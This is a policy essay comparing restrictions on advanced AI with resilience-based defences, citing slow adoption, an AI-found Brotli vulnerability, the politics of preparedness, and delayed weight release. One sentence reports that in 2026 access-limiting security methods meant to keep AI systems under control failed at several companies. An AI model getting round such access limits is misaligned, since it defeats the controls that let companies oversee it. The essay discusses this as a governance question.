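Critics of restricting advanced AI raise three objections. First, they doubt that restrictions would work for long. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build a given model, and a government would need ever more intrusive surveillance to stop them all. Second, restrictions create new dangers. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, they gain great power, and a fault in one widely used model affects everyone who depends on it. Third, a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests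 from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could advertise a product or trick someone into revealing a password, so the better defence may be a filter on the recipient's email.

Adoption figures give their view some support. AI test scores have risen quickly, but most American companies still do not use AI, and most companies in McKinsey's survey report no effect on profits. Slow adoption gives people time to find and correct problems. Resilience also helps when a model's weights have been released and no later rule can recall them. A bank that has stopped identifying customers by voice is protected from every voice-copying program, including those its government does not know about.

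A flaw that OpenAI found during its September pause shows both the promise of this approach and its main difficulty. The flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. AI helped defenders find it before any known attack. But Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. The correction took more than seven months to reach users, and Equifax's experience suggests that some organisations will take longer still to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that restricting AI models would not have delivered the update any faster. Restrictions might still have given defenders more time before attackers had the same tools.

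Resilience also has a control problem. Someone must pay for better defences before the harm occurs, and American voters have rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness. The people at risk may be unable to protect themselves. A small hospital, for example, may not be able to afford security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI systems under control partly with familiar security methods, such as limiting what the systems can access. In 2026 those methods failed at companies that had strong reasons to make them work, although the companies fixed many of the weaknesses within weeks.

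The two approaches conflict less than the debate suggests, because incident reports and audits restrict very little and show defenders what to prepare for. The disagreement is mainly about harms so large or so fast that society could not recover from the first one, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. If tests suggest that a model could contribute to such a harm, delaying the release of its weights preserves the option of withholding them, which publication would permanently remove. The delay should have an end date and a purpose, such as giving vaccine makers or software companies early access to the model, because waiting without preparing would leave society just as vulnerable when someone else releases a similar one.
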